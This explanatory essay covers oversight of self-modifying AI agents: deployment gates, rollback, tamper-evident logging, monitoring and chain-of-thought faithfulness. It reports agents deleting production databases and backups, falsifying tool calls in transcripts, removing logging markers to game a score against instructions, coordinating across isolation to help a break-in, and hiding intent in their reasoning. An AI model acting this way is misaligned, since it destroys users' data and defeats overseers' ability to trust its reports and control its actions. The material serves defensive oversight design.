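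Railway's own account, Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, explains how this was possible. The agent had found an account-wide access token on the user's machine. A customer who deleted a volume on Railway's website had 48 hours to undo it, but a program that sent the same command through Railway's programming interface deleted the volume at once.

PocketOS began rebuilding what it could by hand, according to TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database (and its backups)*. Tom's Hardware reports that Railway then recovered the data, as the founder publicly confirmed. Railway keeps off-site disaster backups whether or not customers have set up their own, and it now applies the 48-hour delay to all deletions.

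PocketOS could not have counted on this. In *Postgress volume lost*, a thread on Railway's support forum, a customer asked for help with a volume deleted on 13 April, eleven days before the PocketOS incident. An employee replied that deletion through the API was immediate and permanent. In another thread, *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*, a customer had deleted data inside a running database and asked for the same kind of recovery as PocketOS. Someone answered that the two cases were very different, because Railway keeps a snapshot when an entire volume is deleted. If that is right, recovery can depend on which command the agent used.

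Antipov (2026), in *База данных уничтожена. Виноват я* ("Database destroyed. It's my fault"), reports that an agent running Claude Opus 5 destroyed a database after mistaking a live environment for a test environment, and that backups restored only part of the data. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release* reports that an agent wiped months of editing work from a production server.

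Abdelwahab advises making destructive actions slow and recovery fast. Delaying a permanent deletion by 48 hours gives people time to reverse it, and does little harm because few people urgently need data to be gone. Delay helps less with messages. The firm could hold the contract agent's emails to clients for an hour, which would give staff time to stop an obviously wrong one. The delay would not have stopped the list of eleven contracts, because nobody suspected that two were missing.

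### Whether a rollback should skip review

Restoring an earlier version also changes the running agent, and systems differ on whether that version has to pass the gate again. In Exo it does, because the guardian reactivates it, whereas Ouroboros exempts recovery from its review.

While version 42 stays active, the contract agent produces 14 or 15 incomplete lists a day, and any of them might go to a client. If the reviewer doesn't look at the request until the next day, the firm has another 14 or 15 to deal with. Version 41 has already passed the gate, so a second review may also seem pointless.

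An older version of a tool passed the deployment gate that existed at the time, but tests written since then have never run on it. Suppose version 39 let every employee search the personnel contracts, and version 40 removed that access. An operator who restores version 39 in a hurry gives every employee access again. The older version may also misread stored files if a later version converted them to a new format.

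An agent that could trigger a rollback without review could bypass the deployment gate by picking an old version with looser limits. Someone other than the agent therefore has to decide when to roll back and to which version, and any permission the firm has withdrawn should stay withdrawn whichever version is active.

Most of the delay comes from waiting for people. Fifty questions in an eight-hour day is about one every ten minutes, so a five-minute automatic check would affect less than one question on average. The firm can also choose a fallback version in advance and run its current tests on it every night. An operator could then activate the fallback immediately and have a colleague review the decision the next day. Any other old version would have to pass the full gate. If the fallback fails too, the operator can switch the agent off, and staff can search the contracts themselves until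 a repaired version is ready.

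## What a full log contains and who can alter it

To correct the incomplete lists from version 42, the firm with the contract agent needs to know which questions staff asked, what the agent answered and who received the answers. Premise 5 is that the record of these actions is complete and that the agent can't alter it.

### Version history, event log and transcript

Three records remain from the day the agent emailed eleven contracts to a client.

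| Record | Who writes it | What it holds from that day | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version history | The version control system, at each commit | The sixty changed lines of version 42 | It doesn't cover what the tool did when it ran |
| Event log | The harness, as each event happens | The query, the eleven results and the email, with times | It lacks anything the harness doesn't record |
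| Transcript | The model and the harness together | The sentence "I searched all contracts" | It includes the model's claims, true or false |

The version history shows that version 42 existed, but not whether it ever ran. Operators need the activation entries in the event log to connect a version with the answers it produced. *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024), an early proposal for such logs, suggested recording changes in an agent's state, such as updated weights, and how the agent manages its memory.

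The transcript is the easiest of the three to read and the least reliable. It mixes tool results that the harness inserts with text that the model writes, and the two can look the same. Agents may also falsify it. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by the AI evaluation organisation METR, found small falsified tool calls in about 7% of the transcripts it examined from an incident at OpenAI.

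### What an entry has to contain

A log that lists every action can still be of little use if its entries lack detail. *Auditable Agents* (2026) gives the example of a log that records a database call but omits the query and the returned data. The paper therefore separately measures the share of relevant actions that appear in the log and whether each entry has enough detail for someone to reconstruct the action.

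Staff asked the contract agent about 450 questions in nine days. A log with only the time of each search would cover all 450, but the firm couldn't use it to tell which answers were incomplete. If the log also included the queries, the firm could rerun every search. If it included the results as well, the firm could automatically compare the old and new lists and contact only the people who had received an incomplete one.

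To reconstruct a run, an investigator needs roughly these fields:

| Field | Example | What the investigator learns |
|---|---|---|
| Position and time | Entry 20,417, at 10:14:07 | The order of events |
| Run and parent event | Run 388, started by an employee's question | Which actions belong to the same task |
| Active version | The manifest hash of version 42 | Which code, prompt, memory and model were in use |
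| Type of event | Tool call | Whether the model wrote text or the harness did something |
| Complete input | The search terms and all settings | How to repeat the action |
| Complete output or error | The identifiers of eleven contracts | What the agent had in front of it when it wrote the email |
| Authority | The permission that covers email to clients | Who allowed the action |
| Outside reference | The mail server's number for the message | Where to confirm that the action happened |

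Some designs add fields that protect the entry itself. *SMCP* (2026), a proposal for securing the connection between agents and tools, gives each entry an identifier for the whole chain of calls, a digital signature and the signer's identity. It also records separate times for the call, the response and the signing.

The log has to keep the model's answer to every call, because the same model can answer the same input differently and an investigator can't recover a lost answer by asking again. The harness usually resends the entire history with each call, so the log can save space by storing only what is new. But if the harness condenses or drops old material, the investigator also needs the code that did so to reconstruct the input, which is another reason to record the active version.

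### Raw reasoning and summaries

Many models write out their reasoning before they act. A firm that runs its own model can log all of this reasoning, but a firm that rents one can log only what the provider returns, which may be the raw reasoning, a summary or nothing. METR's investigators read raw reasoning on OpenAI's premises, but OpenAI, citing intellectual property, let them publish only thirty raw excerpts, and they paraphrased others.

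A "full" conversation log from a rented model may therefore lack the reasoning text that the model produced before its decision. A summary can omit the sentence an investigator needs, such as a complaint about the time limit on slow tools. The log should at least label reasoning as raw or summarised, so that nobody mistakes one for the other. Even the raw text may not show what caused the behaviour.

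### A perfect score from a missing marker

While working on the Darwin Gödel Machine, Zhang and colleagues found that a transcript can record events that never happened. When the input to Claude 3.5 Sonnet became very long, the model tended to write a tool call and its result as ordinary text without making the call. In one transcript, it ran no tests but wrote out a test command, followed by output showing six passing tests and a total time of 0.001 seconds. It then explained what each test had checked and declared the bug fixed.

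The researchers set the system to reduce this behaviour over 150 rounds, with each new agent attempting three tasks from SWE-bench Verified. Whenever an agent actually used a tool, its code wrote special markers into the record. A checking function searched the model's own text for those markers, which would show that the model was imitating a tool call. An agent could earn up to 1 point per task for having no invented calls and, if it had none, up to 1 more for using tools in every call to the model. The final score was the average over the three tasks, so the maximum was 2.0.

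Version 96 was an honest but partial solution. It scored 1.67, the average for an agent that gets 2 points on two tasks and 1 on the third. Its ancestors had first improved how they recorded tool use, to detect invented calls more reliably, and then tried remedies such as removing an invented call from the output.

Version 114 reached 2.0 after only two modifications by removing the code that wrote the markers, despite an instruction not to change them. This left the checking function with nothing to find but did not solve the problem. A gate that activated the highest-scoring version would have chosen version 114 over version 96.

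The diff shows how it got the score. It removes the lines that wrote markers for the tool's name, input and result, and adds a block that stores the same three items in what a comment calls a "structured format". It also removes the marker for the model's response a few lines further down. A hurried reviewer could easily take this for tidying, because the new code still records every tool call. To recognise the problem, the reviewer has to know that another program depends on the markers.

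Zhang and colleagues hid the checking function from the agents, and report that this kind of cheating was more common when the function was visible. But hiding it could not protect the markers it read, because the code that wrote them was in a file the agent could edit.

The code that writes the log therefore has to be outside the part of the harness that the agent is allowed to edit. In Exo, for example, a protected layer keeps an append-only history. With such a log, Version 114 could have reorganised its notes on tool use without affecting the evidence for its score. The log would also have shown that the six tests were invented, because it would have contained no command that ran them.

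### How a hash chain works

Keeping the logging code out of reach protects new entries. Old entries need protection too, because an agent or an intruder may gain access to the storage later. Hash chaining, which git also uses for commits, makes alterations detectable. The program computes each entry's hash from the entry and the previous hash together:

h(n) = H(entry n, h(n−1)).

In this example, the hashes are invented and shortened to four characters.

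| Entry | Text | Input to the hash function | Hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Search for penalties for late delivery | Entry 1 and a fixed starting value | 5e1a |
| 2 | Search returned 11 contracts | Entry 2 and 5e1a | c207 |
| 3 | Emailed 11 contracts to client | Entry 3 and c207 | 94bd |

Suppose an intruder changes "11" to "13" in entry 2. An auditor who recomputes the hash gets 31f8 instead of c207 and knows something is wrong. If the intruder also replaces c207 with 31f8, the mismatch moves to entry 3, whose hash depended on c207.

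But the intruder can recompute the hash for entry 3 too and get, say, 7d60. The hash function is public, and recomputing even a long chain takes little time. The altered log is then as consistent as the original, so an auditor who has only the log can't detect the change. The intruder could also delete entry 3, which leaves a valid chain of two entries.

Both tricks fail if the firm has stored the hash 94bd somewhere the intruder can't write, such as another company's server or a public register of hashes. The altered log ends in 7d60 and the shortened one in c207, so neither matches. Since each hash depends on all earlier entries, the firm needs only that one stored hash to detect changes anywhere in the log up to that point. If the firm stores the latest hash elsewhere once an hour, an intruder can still rewrite up to an hour of entries without detection.

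*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* recommends this combination of append-only storage, hash chains and an outside copy, because an attacker who takes over an agent could otherwise erase the evidence. It adds that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology has called for logs that the agents themselves can't tamper with.

A hash chain doesn't establish that an entry was true when the program wrote it, or that the program logged every event. If version 114 had kept its record in a hash chain, the markers would still have been missing even though every hash was correct.

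### LogAct's shared log

In most harnesses, logging is something the program does alongside its work, so a fault or an edit can skip it. Balakrishnan, Bharambe and colleagues (2026), in *LogAct*, a design from Meta, make the log the only route by which an action can happen. They split the agent into four components that communicate through a shared append-only log:

| Component | What it does | What it may add to the log |
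|---|---|---|
| Driver | Calls the model and reads its answer | The model's output and the action it intends |
| Voters | Check the intended action against rules or with another model | Votes |
| Decider | Applies the current voting policy | A decision to go ahead or stop |
| Executor | Carries out approved actions | Results |

Before the contract agent emails a client, the driver writes the intended email to the log. The voters read it there and add their votes, and then the decider adds its decision. The executor sends the email only after these steps, then records the result. Users can add messages to the log at any time, but only administrators can change the policy.

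Logging the intention first also helps after a crash. If the log shows an approved email but no result, the operators know the message may or may not have gone out and can check the mail server. A harness that logs only completed actions would have no entry for the email.

The executor runs code that the model wrote, so it is the component most likely to go wrong. The log system therefore enforces separate permissions for each type of entry, and the executor can't add a vote or a decision. It can still report false results. Balakrishnan and colleagues consider a case where the executor runs code that makes it misreport everything it does afterwards. The log remains a correct list of approved actions but no longer matches what happened, and someone has to compare it with the outside world to detect the mismatch.

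Their experiments don't fully achieve the separation. The voters and the decider ran as separate processes from the executor, but the driver, which records intentions, shared the executor's environment, so a compromised executor might have been able to interfere with it. Only one of their three implementations, LogClaw, can separate the driver from the executor.

They also tested whether voters could stop attacks hidden in the data that an agent reads. With an older model on the AgentDojo benchmark, rule-based voting cut the success rate of attacks from 48.2% to 1.4%. A language model had written the rules after examining the older model's runs, so new attacks would probably succeed more often. The rules also blocked some legitimate work. Adding a second voter that was itself a language model reduced the loss on ordinary tasks to 3%, but tasks then took 82% longer than without any defence.

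The logs took up little storage. A thirty-second programming task produced about 80 kilobytes of log, 70 of which were the standing instructions. At that rate, 50 tasks a day would produce about 1.5 gigabytes in a year.

### A log of attempted changes to skills

Version histories usually contain only the changes that succeeded. If the contract agent tried five times to loosen a rule in one of its skills and was refused each time, its commit history would show none of the attempts. Metere (2026), in *Skills as Verifiable Artifacts*, proposes a hash-chained audit log that would include all five. Each entry has the hash of the skill before and after the proposed edit, and the operator's decision. An approved edit produces a new skill, which needs fresh verification before the next session.

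For actions that the system can't undo, such as sending an email, the log has separate entries for the request, the decision and the outcome, linked by a shared identifier. The agent has to give its reasoning with the request, before it receives the decision.

Metere also gives a test of whether the log is complete. The effects an observer can find in the outside world must correspond one to one with the actions the log lists as approved and executed. If the mail server shows 40 emails from the contract agent and the log shows 39, one email bypassed the log. If the log shows 40 and the server 39, the log lists an email that never went out.

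This is a practical way to check premise 5, because the mail server's records don't depend on the agent. It works only for actions that leave a trace outside the agent's own log. If the agent reads a confidential contract it has no reason to open, the firm can check this only if the archive keeps its own record of who opened each document.

The proposal assumes that nobody has broken into the log's storage. A firm that can't assume this also needs the outside copy of the latest hash.

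### How much of the log someone has to read

Since storage is cheap, a firm can keep almost everything, but it can't read almost everything. The usual answer is to read a random sample. If a share *p* of changes is bad, the chance that a sample of *n* contains at least one bad change is

P = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

| Share of changes that are bad | Sample of 100 | Sample of 300 | Sample of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
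| 1 in 100 | 63% | 95% | Over 99.9% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10% | 26% | 63% |

Reading a sample of 300 of Ouroboros's 1,085 commits is manageable. At ten minutes each, it would take 50 hours, or less than twenty minutes a day over the 161 days. Sampling is a good way to learn that an agent makes bad changes, but it is unlikely to find them all. If eleven of the 1,085 commits were bad, the sample would contain about three, and the other eight would stay in the code.

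These percentages also assume that the reader recognises a bad change. If readers miss half of the bad changes, the chance of finding one in a sample of 300 falls from 95% to 78%. The change of format in version 114 shows that a bad diff can look harmless. Readers should look at every change to logging, permissions or the gate, and sample only the rest. The sample has to be chosen after the agent has committed its changes, by a method the agent can't predict. Otherwise, the agent could put doubtful changes where nobody will look.

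### What investigators reconstructed at OpenAI

An incident in July 2026 shows what investigators can recover from a very large record. During security tests, AI agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another exchanged messages through a shared software repository. Hundreds of them then helped break into systems at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets.

Two people from METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days on OpenAI's premises. They worked from about 1,300 transcripts and a copy of the improvised message board, whose 1.2 million entries formed over 70,000 messages and files. They traced messages to the agents that wrote and read them, which showed that about 1,200 agents had used the board and about 700 had joined the attack. They could also follow how work passed between agents.

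To find out how much was missing, the investigators picked 100 messages at random and looked in the transcripts for the action that had produced each one. They concluded that they had a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board. Some of the rest was missing because resets of the agents' environments had wiped recent entries. The transcripts also lacked timestamps for individual actions, so the investigators had to estimate the times. They checked their method against 20 exact times that OpenAI retrieved for them.

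Three people could not read more than a thousand transcripts, many of them millions of words long, so AI agents did most of the reading. This cost about $400,000 in computing, or roughly $300 per transcript. The reading agents made serious mistakes. One missed a large amount of data while preparing a chart, and another reported nonexistent differences between two datasets. They also ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the incident, and METR could not rule out that some of their analysis was deliberately misleading. A firm that uses AI to read its agents' logs would do better to use a different model from the one under investigation.

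OpenAI's technical report gives a timeline that starts in May. On 27 June, two weeks before the break-in, a monitoring tool raised an alert, and staff traced the activity to a test in which agents were using the repository as a message board. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the test. According to the report, the leaders responsible for incident response did not recognise how significant the messages were at the time. OpenAI had held evidence of unwanted communication for more than three weeks when it linked its agents to the break-in on 20 July. It made the link after it found Hugging Face credentials among preserved files and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them.

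### Privacy and deletion

A complete log also puts the people in it at risk. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* points out that it may contain entire tasks, intermediate reasoning and personal data that the agent retrieved, which makes it a valuable target for thieves. The contract agent's log would hold salaries, clients' terms and the questions each employee asked. An employee without access to the personnel archive could learn much of its content from the log.

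The firm can record less and still reconstruct events. If the archive keeps old versions of its documents, the log needs only each contract's identifier and version, and an investigator with permission can look up the text. The firm can also encrypt sensitive fields and give access only for stated purposes.

Personal content is hard to delete from a hash chain because removing an entry breaks the chain. A firm can instead encrypt the content, store it separately and put only a hash of the encrypted text in the chain. If the firm later destroys the key, nobody can read the content, but the chain still shows that an entry existed and when. Investigators also lose the content permanently, so the firm has to decide how long it might need the content.

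### Logging duties in the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act will soon require high-risk systems to be technically able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime, according to the European Commission's *Article 12* page. The logs must help identify situations in which the system may present a risk or undergo a substantial modification, which is relevant to an agent that rewrites its own tools. The article specifies minimum fields only for certain biometric identification systems. These fields include the start and end of each use and the people who verified the results.

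According to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, organisations that use a high-risk system must keep any logs they control for at least six months, unless other laws, particularly data protection laws, provide otherwise. Article 19, reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, sets the same minimum for providers.

These duties do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) sets two dates:

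| Type of high-risk system | Duties apply from |
|---|---|
| Uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as recruitment | 2 December 2027 |
| Systems covered by product safety law under Annex I, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |

The contract agent would probably not count as high-risk, but an agent that ranked job applicants would. A system already on the market before the relevant date is subject to the rules only if its design changes significantly afterwards, though systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. The provision doesn't specify whether an agent's changes to itself count as design changes. If they do, an agent could become subject to the Act by rewriting its own tools.

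Article 12 has no rule about who may alter a log, so a system whose agent can edit its own entries could satisfy the article's wording. The six-month minimum for keeping logs may also be too short, because an agent can follow a rule for years after writing it. If the rule causes harm in the eighth month, a firm that kept its logs only for the minimum period will have the text of the rule in its version history but no record of the events that led the agent to write it.

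## Why an agent's stated reason may not be the cause of what it did

Even a complete log of what the contract agent wrote about version 42 might not establish why the agent wrote that version. Premise 6 requires that speed, the reason given in the commit message, was the real reason.

### Cause, reasoning, explanation and justification

"Reason" can mean several things, which the contract agent helps to separate.

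| Term | Meaning | In the contract agent |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | Whatever made the difference to what the agent did | Perhaps the forty-second searches, perhaps a new time limit on slow tools |
| Reasoning | Text the model writes before it acts | A passage working out that an index would avoid opening 9,000 files |
| Explanation | Text the model writes afterwards about why it acted | The commit message |
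| Justification | A consideration that supports the change, whoever thinks of it | Staff get answers in under a second |

A justification can be sound even if it played no part in the decision. Suppose an agent says it rewrote its search tool to give faster answers, when it only wanted to get around a time limit. Faster answers are still worth having, so a reviewer deciding whether to approve the new version can judge the justification and ignore the cause. An investigator needs to know the cause, because the agent will probably rewrite the next slow tool too, and repairing the search tool won't prevent that.

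Faithfulness is the degree to which a stated reason reports what produced the behaviour. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) sets out requirements for a faithful chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before it answers. Replacing any step with its opposite has to change the conclusion. The conclusion has to depend on the steps and not on something unstated. The account has to include every important cause, though not every calculation inside the model. The paper also requires valid logic, which is more debatable, since a model that reasons badly could report its bad reasoning accurately.

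Psychologists have found that people's stated reasons may not be the causes of what they did either. *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), by Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson, describes shoppers choosing among four identical pairs of stockings. They strongly favoured the pair on the far right, but none of them gave its position as a reason. Šekrst's *One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest* (2026) recounts Michael Gazzaniga's studies of patients whose brain hemispheres surgeons had disconnected to treat epilepsy. When only the right hemisphere saw the word "walk", a patient would get up and walk. The left hemisphere, which controls speech and had not seen the word, then produced a fluent reason. These people gave wrong reasons without lying, and a wrong reason in a commit message isn't evidence that an agent is lying.

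### Planting a hint

Researchers can't look up the true cause of a model's answer, so they plant one:

1. They ask the model a question and record its answer.
2. They ask again with a hint that favours a particular wrong answer.
3. They keep the cases where the model switches to the hinted answer.
4. They check whether its reasoning acknowledges the hint.

The firm could run a similar test on twenty copies of version 41, ten with the time limit and ten without. If nine of the copies with the limit rewrote the search tool and only one of the others did, the limit would be a cause, and a commit message that mentioned only speed would be incomplete.

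Barez and colleagues recount the early results. In 2023, Turpin and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 prompts with example questions whose correct option was always in the same position. The models often picked that position on new questions, and their accuracy fell by as much as 36%. But their explanations never mentioned the pattern. In 2025, Chen and colleagues found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged a planted answer about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 did so about 39% of the time.

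The widest test so far is by Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, who ran 12 open-weight reasoning models on 498 multiple-choice questions. In 10,276 cases, a written hint moved the model to the hinted answer, and the reasoning acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of them. The rate ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale and had little to do with a model's size. The kind of hint mattered a great deal:

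| What the hint said | Share of reasoning that acknowledged it |
|---|---|
| The model had chosen this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 53.9% |
| Data attached to the question marks this answer as correct | 69.9% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% |
| Someone took this answer from the key without permission | 79.4% |

The lowest figure is the most worrying for an agent with a memory, because a note it left during earlier work is much like a claim about what it chose before.

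These percentages depend on what counts as an acknowledgement. Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether the reasoning relied on the hint. A method that first accepted any phrase suggesting the hint, such as a mention of the professor, gave 82.6% overall. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% in Young's study, almost double the figure from Chen and colleagues, probably in part because Young's hints were more explicit. Some answers might also have changed even without the hint, in which case the model had nothing to acknowledge.

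Young also compared the reasoning with the final answer that a user sees. In a rough keyword count, about 87.5% of the reasoning texts mentioned the hint, but only about 28.6% of the final answers did. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93.0% and 0.0%. Young calls this suppression, but a model told to select one option has little reason to mention what influenced it. A commit message is closer to a final answer than to the reasoning, so a firm that keeps only commit messages may be discarding the better evidence.

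Young's hints are hard to miss. In *Chain-of-Thought Monitoring Can Be Unreliable in Implicit-Influence Settings*, Duzan and Stickland (2026) instead used passing remarks, such as one about an airline's labour practices. A GPT-5 monitor read the reasoning of seven models and was told which remark to look for. On everyday choices such as booking a flight, it detected the influence in only 16% of the cases where the remark had changed the model's choice.

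The monitor did much better on coding tasks, in which the models had to choose a library of ready-made code and the remarks concerned matters such as a colleague's preference. Its combined detection score, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.81 for coding and between 0.16 and 0.49 for the other three kinds of task. This is encouraging because, of the four, choosing a library is the most like choosing how to rebuild a tool.

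A well-meant instruction can make detection harder. Duzan and Stickland added system prompts that a developer might use to keep a model on topic, such as instructions to concentrate on practical factors. On the everyday choices, detection fell to as low as 5%, though the remarks still changed the models' decisions. Similarly, a firm that tells its agent to give only technical reasons for its changes may get technical reasons without removing any other influence.

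### Cutting or corrupting the written reasoning

Researchers can also test whether a model's written reasoning affects its answer by altering the reasoning. In 2023, Lanham and colleagues shortened it, paraphrased it or inserted mistakes, then checked whether the answers changed. How much the answers changed varied widely between tasks. Barez and colleagues give the example of a model that still answered 12 for the square root of 144 after the step "144 = 12 × 12" was removed.

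Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, take a question that a model has answered correctly, make one step of its reasoning false, delete everything after that step and let the model continue. The model may ignore the false step, correct it openly or follow it to a wrong answer. With the same kinds of false statement, Gemma-2-9B followed the error to a wrong answer in 22.3% of cases on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, and in 40.9% on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of harder reasoning tasks. On school mathematics, which was easiest for the model, the figure was 6.5%.

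These results suggest that the text matters more when the task is harder for the model, but they could also mean that a model unsure of its answer is easier to mislead. Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, provide evidence that a model can follow text it doesn't need. They tested five small models on four kinds of two-option question. Replacing the reasoning with an ellipsis changed at most 20% of the answers in 18 of the 20 combinations of model and task. Yet on questions about anachronisms, substituting misleading reasoning changed more than half of each model's answers.

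Jia and Mu conclude that a monitor learns nothing from an agent's reasoning on easy tasks, and that on hard tasks an error spreads before the monitor can step in. The second problem matters less for an agent behind a deployment gate, because a reviewer can read the reasoning after the agent has finished and before the change goes live.

### Reading a decision before the reasoning starts

As a model processes text, it produces long lists of numbers called activations. A probe is a simple formula that predicts something from them, in this case the model's eventual answer. Cox and colleagues recorded the activations at the last point before the reasoning began. They averaged them over the questions that the model went on to answer with yes, did the same for no, and took the difference:

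w = μ(yes) − μ(no).

The probe predicts yes more strongly when the activations for a new question point more closely in the direction w. The probe's score is the chance that it ranks a random yes case above a random no case, so random guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1. The results for Gemma 2 9B show when the probe works best.

| Task | Accuracy without reasoning | Accuracy with reasoning | Probe score |
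|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting anachronisms | 87.4% | 87.8% | 0.999 |
| Judging social behaviour | 89.8% | 88.6% | 0.996 |
| Judging statements about sport | 77.8% | 89.0% | 0.956 |
| Logical deduction | 65.4% | 89.6% | 0.878 |

The probe could predict the model's answer almost perfectly before the model wrote anything on tasks where written reasoning barely improved accuracy. The probe did worst on logical deduction, where reasoning helped most.

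A good prediction doesn't prove that the model has already decided, because the question itself may make the outcome predictable. Cox and colleagues therefore also tried to change the answer by steering, which means adding a multiple of w to the activations x:

x′ = x + αw.

Steering the model along w changed its answers more often than equally large pushes in unrelated directions. The reasoning sometimes changed to match. In one case, a steered model stated that Lionel Messi was a basketball player and used this to support the wrong answer. But the researchers steered the model throughout its reasoning, so the experiment shows that w affects the answer, not that the answer was fixed before the reasoning began.

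An agent's decision to use a tool can be predicted in the same way. Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, studied two small reasoning models, Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B, which had to decide whether a request called for one of the available tools. Before the reasoning began, probes predicted the decision with scores above 0.9. Steering at full strength reversed between 11% and 79% of the decisions, depending on the model, the benchmark and the steering direction.

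One request was to play the song "Baby Shark", but the only available tool set the volume. Qwen3-4B normally replied that it couldn't play music. When the researchers steered it towards using a tool, it produced reasoning that led to setting the volume to 100. On that benchmark, steering made Qwen3-4B call a tool in 62 of 100 cases where it otherwise wouldn't have. Two AI judges agreed on how to classify 58 of these, and in 53 they found that the model had invented facts or intentions to support the call. When steered away from a tool call, the model hesitated at length more often than it invented facts or intentions.

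In these cases, the researchers caused the change themselves, so they know that the stated reason didn't cause it. This is strong evidence that a model can rationalise a decision, but not of how often it does so when nobody interferes.

*Committed Before Reasoning* (2026) treats it as established that models encode answers early, but how early depends on the task. *Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026) examined two much larger models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B. On easy recall questions, probes could read the final answer long before the text revealed it, and stopping the model once the probe was confident cut the text by up to 80% with similar accuracy. On graduate-level science questions, the reduction was at most 30%, and the models seemed to be working the answer out. When a model changed its answer in the text, the probe's prediction nearly always shifted sharply too.

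In *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied when an agent decided on each move as it crossed a small grid, collected a key and opened a door. They interrupted its reasoning at many points and forced it to choose a direction. Its preference changed six times on average before settling, typically about halfway through the reasoning. In 752 of the 753 decisions where the agent also stated a choice in its reasoning, its preference had settled before that statement.

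The second half of the text may still serve a purpose, such as checking the decision, since someone who checks a sum twice would also count as having settled early by this measure. The first half clearly mattered, because inserting reasoning from another decision changed the agent's choice. An investigator who reads only the sentence announcing a decision may therefore be reading about a choice the agent made several hundred words earlier.

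### The case that written reasoning is not an explanation

Barez and colleagues expect such gaps because a language model computes many things in parallel, while text is a single sequence and so can describe at most part of the computation. For example, researchers who traced Claude 3.5 Haiku's activations as it added 36 and 59 found that it combined a rough estimate of the sum with other calculations. When asked how it got the answer, the model described carrying the one, the method taught in schools.

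Models also make mistakes in their reasoning and correct them without saying so. One wrote that a triangle's longest side was 16, then used the correct value, 13. An auditor who followed the written steps would not arrive at the model's answer.

Training only partly fixes the mismatch between a model's stated reasons and the causes of its actions. In 2024, Tanneru and colleagues tried to steer models towards faithful reasoning, with limited success on complex problems. In 2025, Baker and colleagues found that when training penalised bad intentions in the reasoning, models learned to write harmless-looking reasoning and misbehave anyway.

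Many researchers still rely on a model's chain of thought as an account of its computation. Barez and colleagues had GPT-4o classify 1,000 papers on chain of thought, and it classified 21.7% as relying on it in this way. The share was 40% among papers on medical AI, though there were only 35 of them.

Barez and colleagues recommend keeping written reasoning for communication and monitoring, but testing it before anyone treats it as an explanation. They give three reasons not to accept a model's explanations just because we accept those of people, who also rationalise. In critical work we check people's explanations against documents and other evidence, training can inadvertently teach a model to hide its aims, and we are permitted to inspect a model's activations but not a person's brain.

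### When the text has to carry the computation

The main reply starts from a limit on what a model can do without writing down intermediate results. A model passes its input through a fixed number of layers for each word or piece of a word it produces. *Opening the Black Box* (Pan, Liang and colleagues, 2026) reviews theoretical work showing that a single pass therefore cannot solve some problems that need more successive steps as they grow, such as tracing whether two points in a large network are connected. If the model writes down an intermediate result, it can read it back and continue from there, so the text is part of the computation on such problems.

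Korbak and colleagues from several AI companies and institutes argued in 2025 that this gives developers a chance to watch for misbehaviour. METR argued in August 2025 that written reasoning can be highly informative even if it is unfaithful by a strict standard, because complicated behaviour is hard to carry out without writing some of it down. A monitor can therefore work from a partial explanation. If an agent has to plan how to get around the firm's time limit, one sentence about the limit is enough to raise an alarm.

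Duzan and Stickland tested this by splitting a remark into a chain of facts that the model had to connect. For example, the model had to trace an airline's ownership through several firms to find that its parent company had withheld wages, rather than being told so directly. Detection on everyday choices rose from 12% to 51%. Making the model rely on written reasoning clearly helped, but the monitor still missed about half of the cases.

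The theory doesn't guarantee readable text either. Barez and colleagues cite experiments in which models solved harder problems after producing meaningless filler, such as rows of dots. Some of the benefit of writing may therefore come from the extra computation rather than from what the words mean.

The best evidence on code is *From Faulty Claims to Incorrect Patches* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026), a study of 400 attempts by four open-weight models to fix bugs or add features in real projects. An attempt contained an average of 191 checkable claims, such as claims about what a function does, and at least 9.6% of the claims were false. The researchers traced 127 of the 188 failed attempts to a false claim in the reasoning.

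In one case, an agent had to reserve certain tags for privileged users of a forum. In its reasoning, it considered whether capital letters mattered and concluded, "Probably exact." The forum converts all tags to lower case, so an ordinary user could still create the reserved tag "locked" by typing it in capitals. By reading the agent's reasoning, investigators traced the security hole directly to this mistaken belief.

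Wang and colleagues then replayed the failed attempts and corrected one false claim just before the agent submitted its work. The agent fixed the corresponding defect in 89.0% of 182 replays. This supports their conclusion that the claim had caused the defect less strongly than they say, because telling a programmer about an error usually gets it fixed, whether or not the programmer's notes contained the error. A cleaner test would change the claim when the agent wrote it and let the work continue from there.

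The two sides' evidence mostly covers different tasks. The strongest results against relying on written reasoning come from short questions with a few possible answers, and from small or older models. The strongest results in its favour come from long problems, including code. The two sides' results also concern different uses of the reasoning. A monitor can be useful if the text often contains a warning sign, but premise 6 requires the recorded reason to be the real one every time, which neither side claims.

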